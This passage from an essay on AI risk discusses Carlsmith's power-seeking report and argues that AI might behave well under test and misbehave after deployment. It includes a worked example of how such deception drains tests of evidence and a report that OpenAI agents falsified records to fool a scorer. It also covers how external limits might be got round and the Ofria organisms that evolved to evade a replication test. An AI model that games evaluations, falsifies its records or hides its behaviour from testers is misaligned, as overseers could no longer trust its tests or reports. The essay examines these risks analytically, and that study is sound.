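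Carlsmith's report uses a similar method on a larger scale. He splits the claim that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. One premise covers the incentives to build and deploy such systems, and another covers the difficulty of making them safe. His overall estimate was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in 2022. The figures are rough and subjective, as he says, but a reader who disagrees with him about incentives can replace that one estimate and see how the result changes.

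### What platforms cannot settle

The platform record is more useful for estimating companies' willingness to control AI agents than their ability to do so. Companies that run agents face many of the same pressures as companies that run feeds, and some are the same companies, but the agents themselves have less in common with feeds.

The most important difference, which Carlsmith identifies, is that a sufficiently sophisticated AI system might try to look safer than it is. Aircraft and nuclear plants can also be dangerous, but they never do this. If an AI system had goals that it could pursue better after release, it would have a reason to behave well during tests and misbehave only afterwards. Carlsmith leaves open whether systems will do this in practice. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records in July 2026, but they did so to fool a scorer and didn't try to avoid being stopped.

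Deception would make test results much less informative. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or flawed, and safe systems pass a test 95% of the time. If flawed systems pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the system is flawed from 50% to about 10%. If flawed systems can predict what the testers want and so also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 50%.

External limits don't depend on such tests, which is the strongest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour. Carlsmith similarly argues that a business can safely hire a contractor who cares only about his own money, as long as it doesn't give him access to the company bank account. But he adds that this works only while the company's security is good enough to stop him hacking in. No company has had to protect itself from its own feed in this way, so the platform record contains no evidence on how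 long such limits would hold against a system trying to get round them.

A system can defeat a test without a plan or even much intelligence. Carlsmith recounts how Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, tried to limit how fast simulated organisms multiplied. His program tested every mutant separately and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating until it was over. When Ofria randomised the test conditions to make them harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, and enough of them passed the test to go on multiplying outside it.
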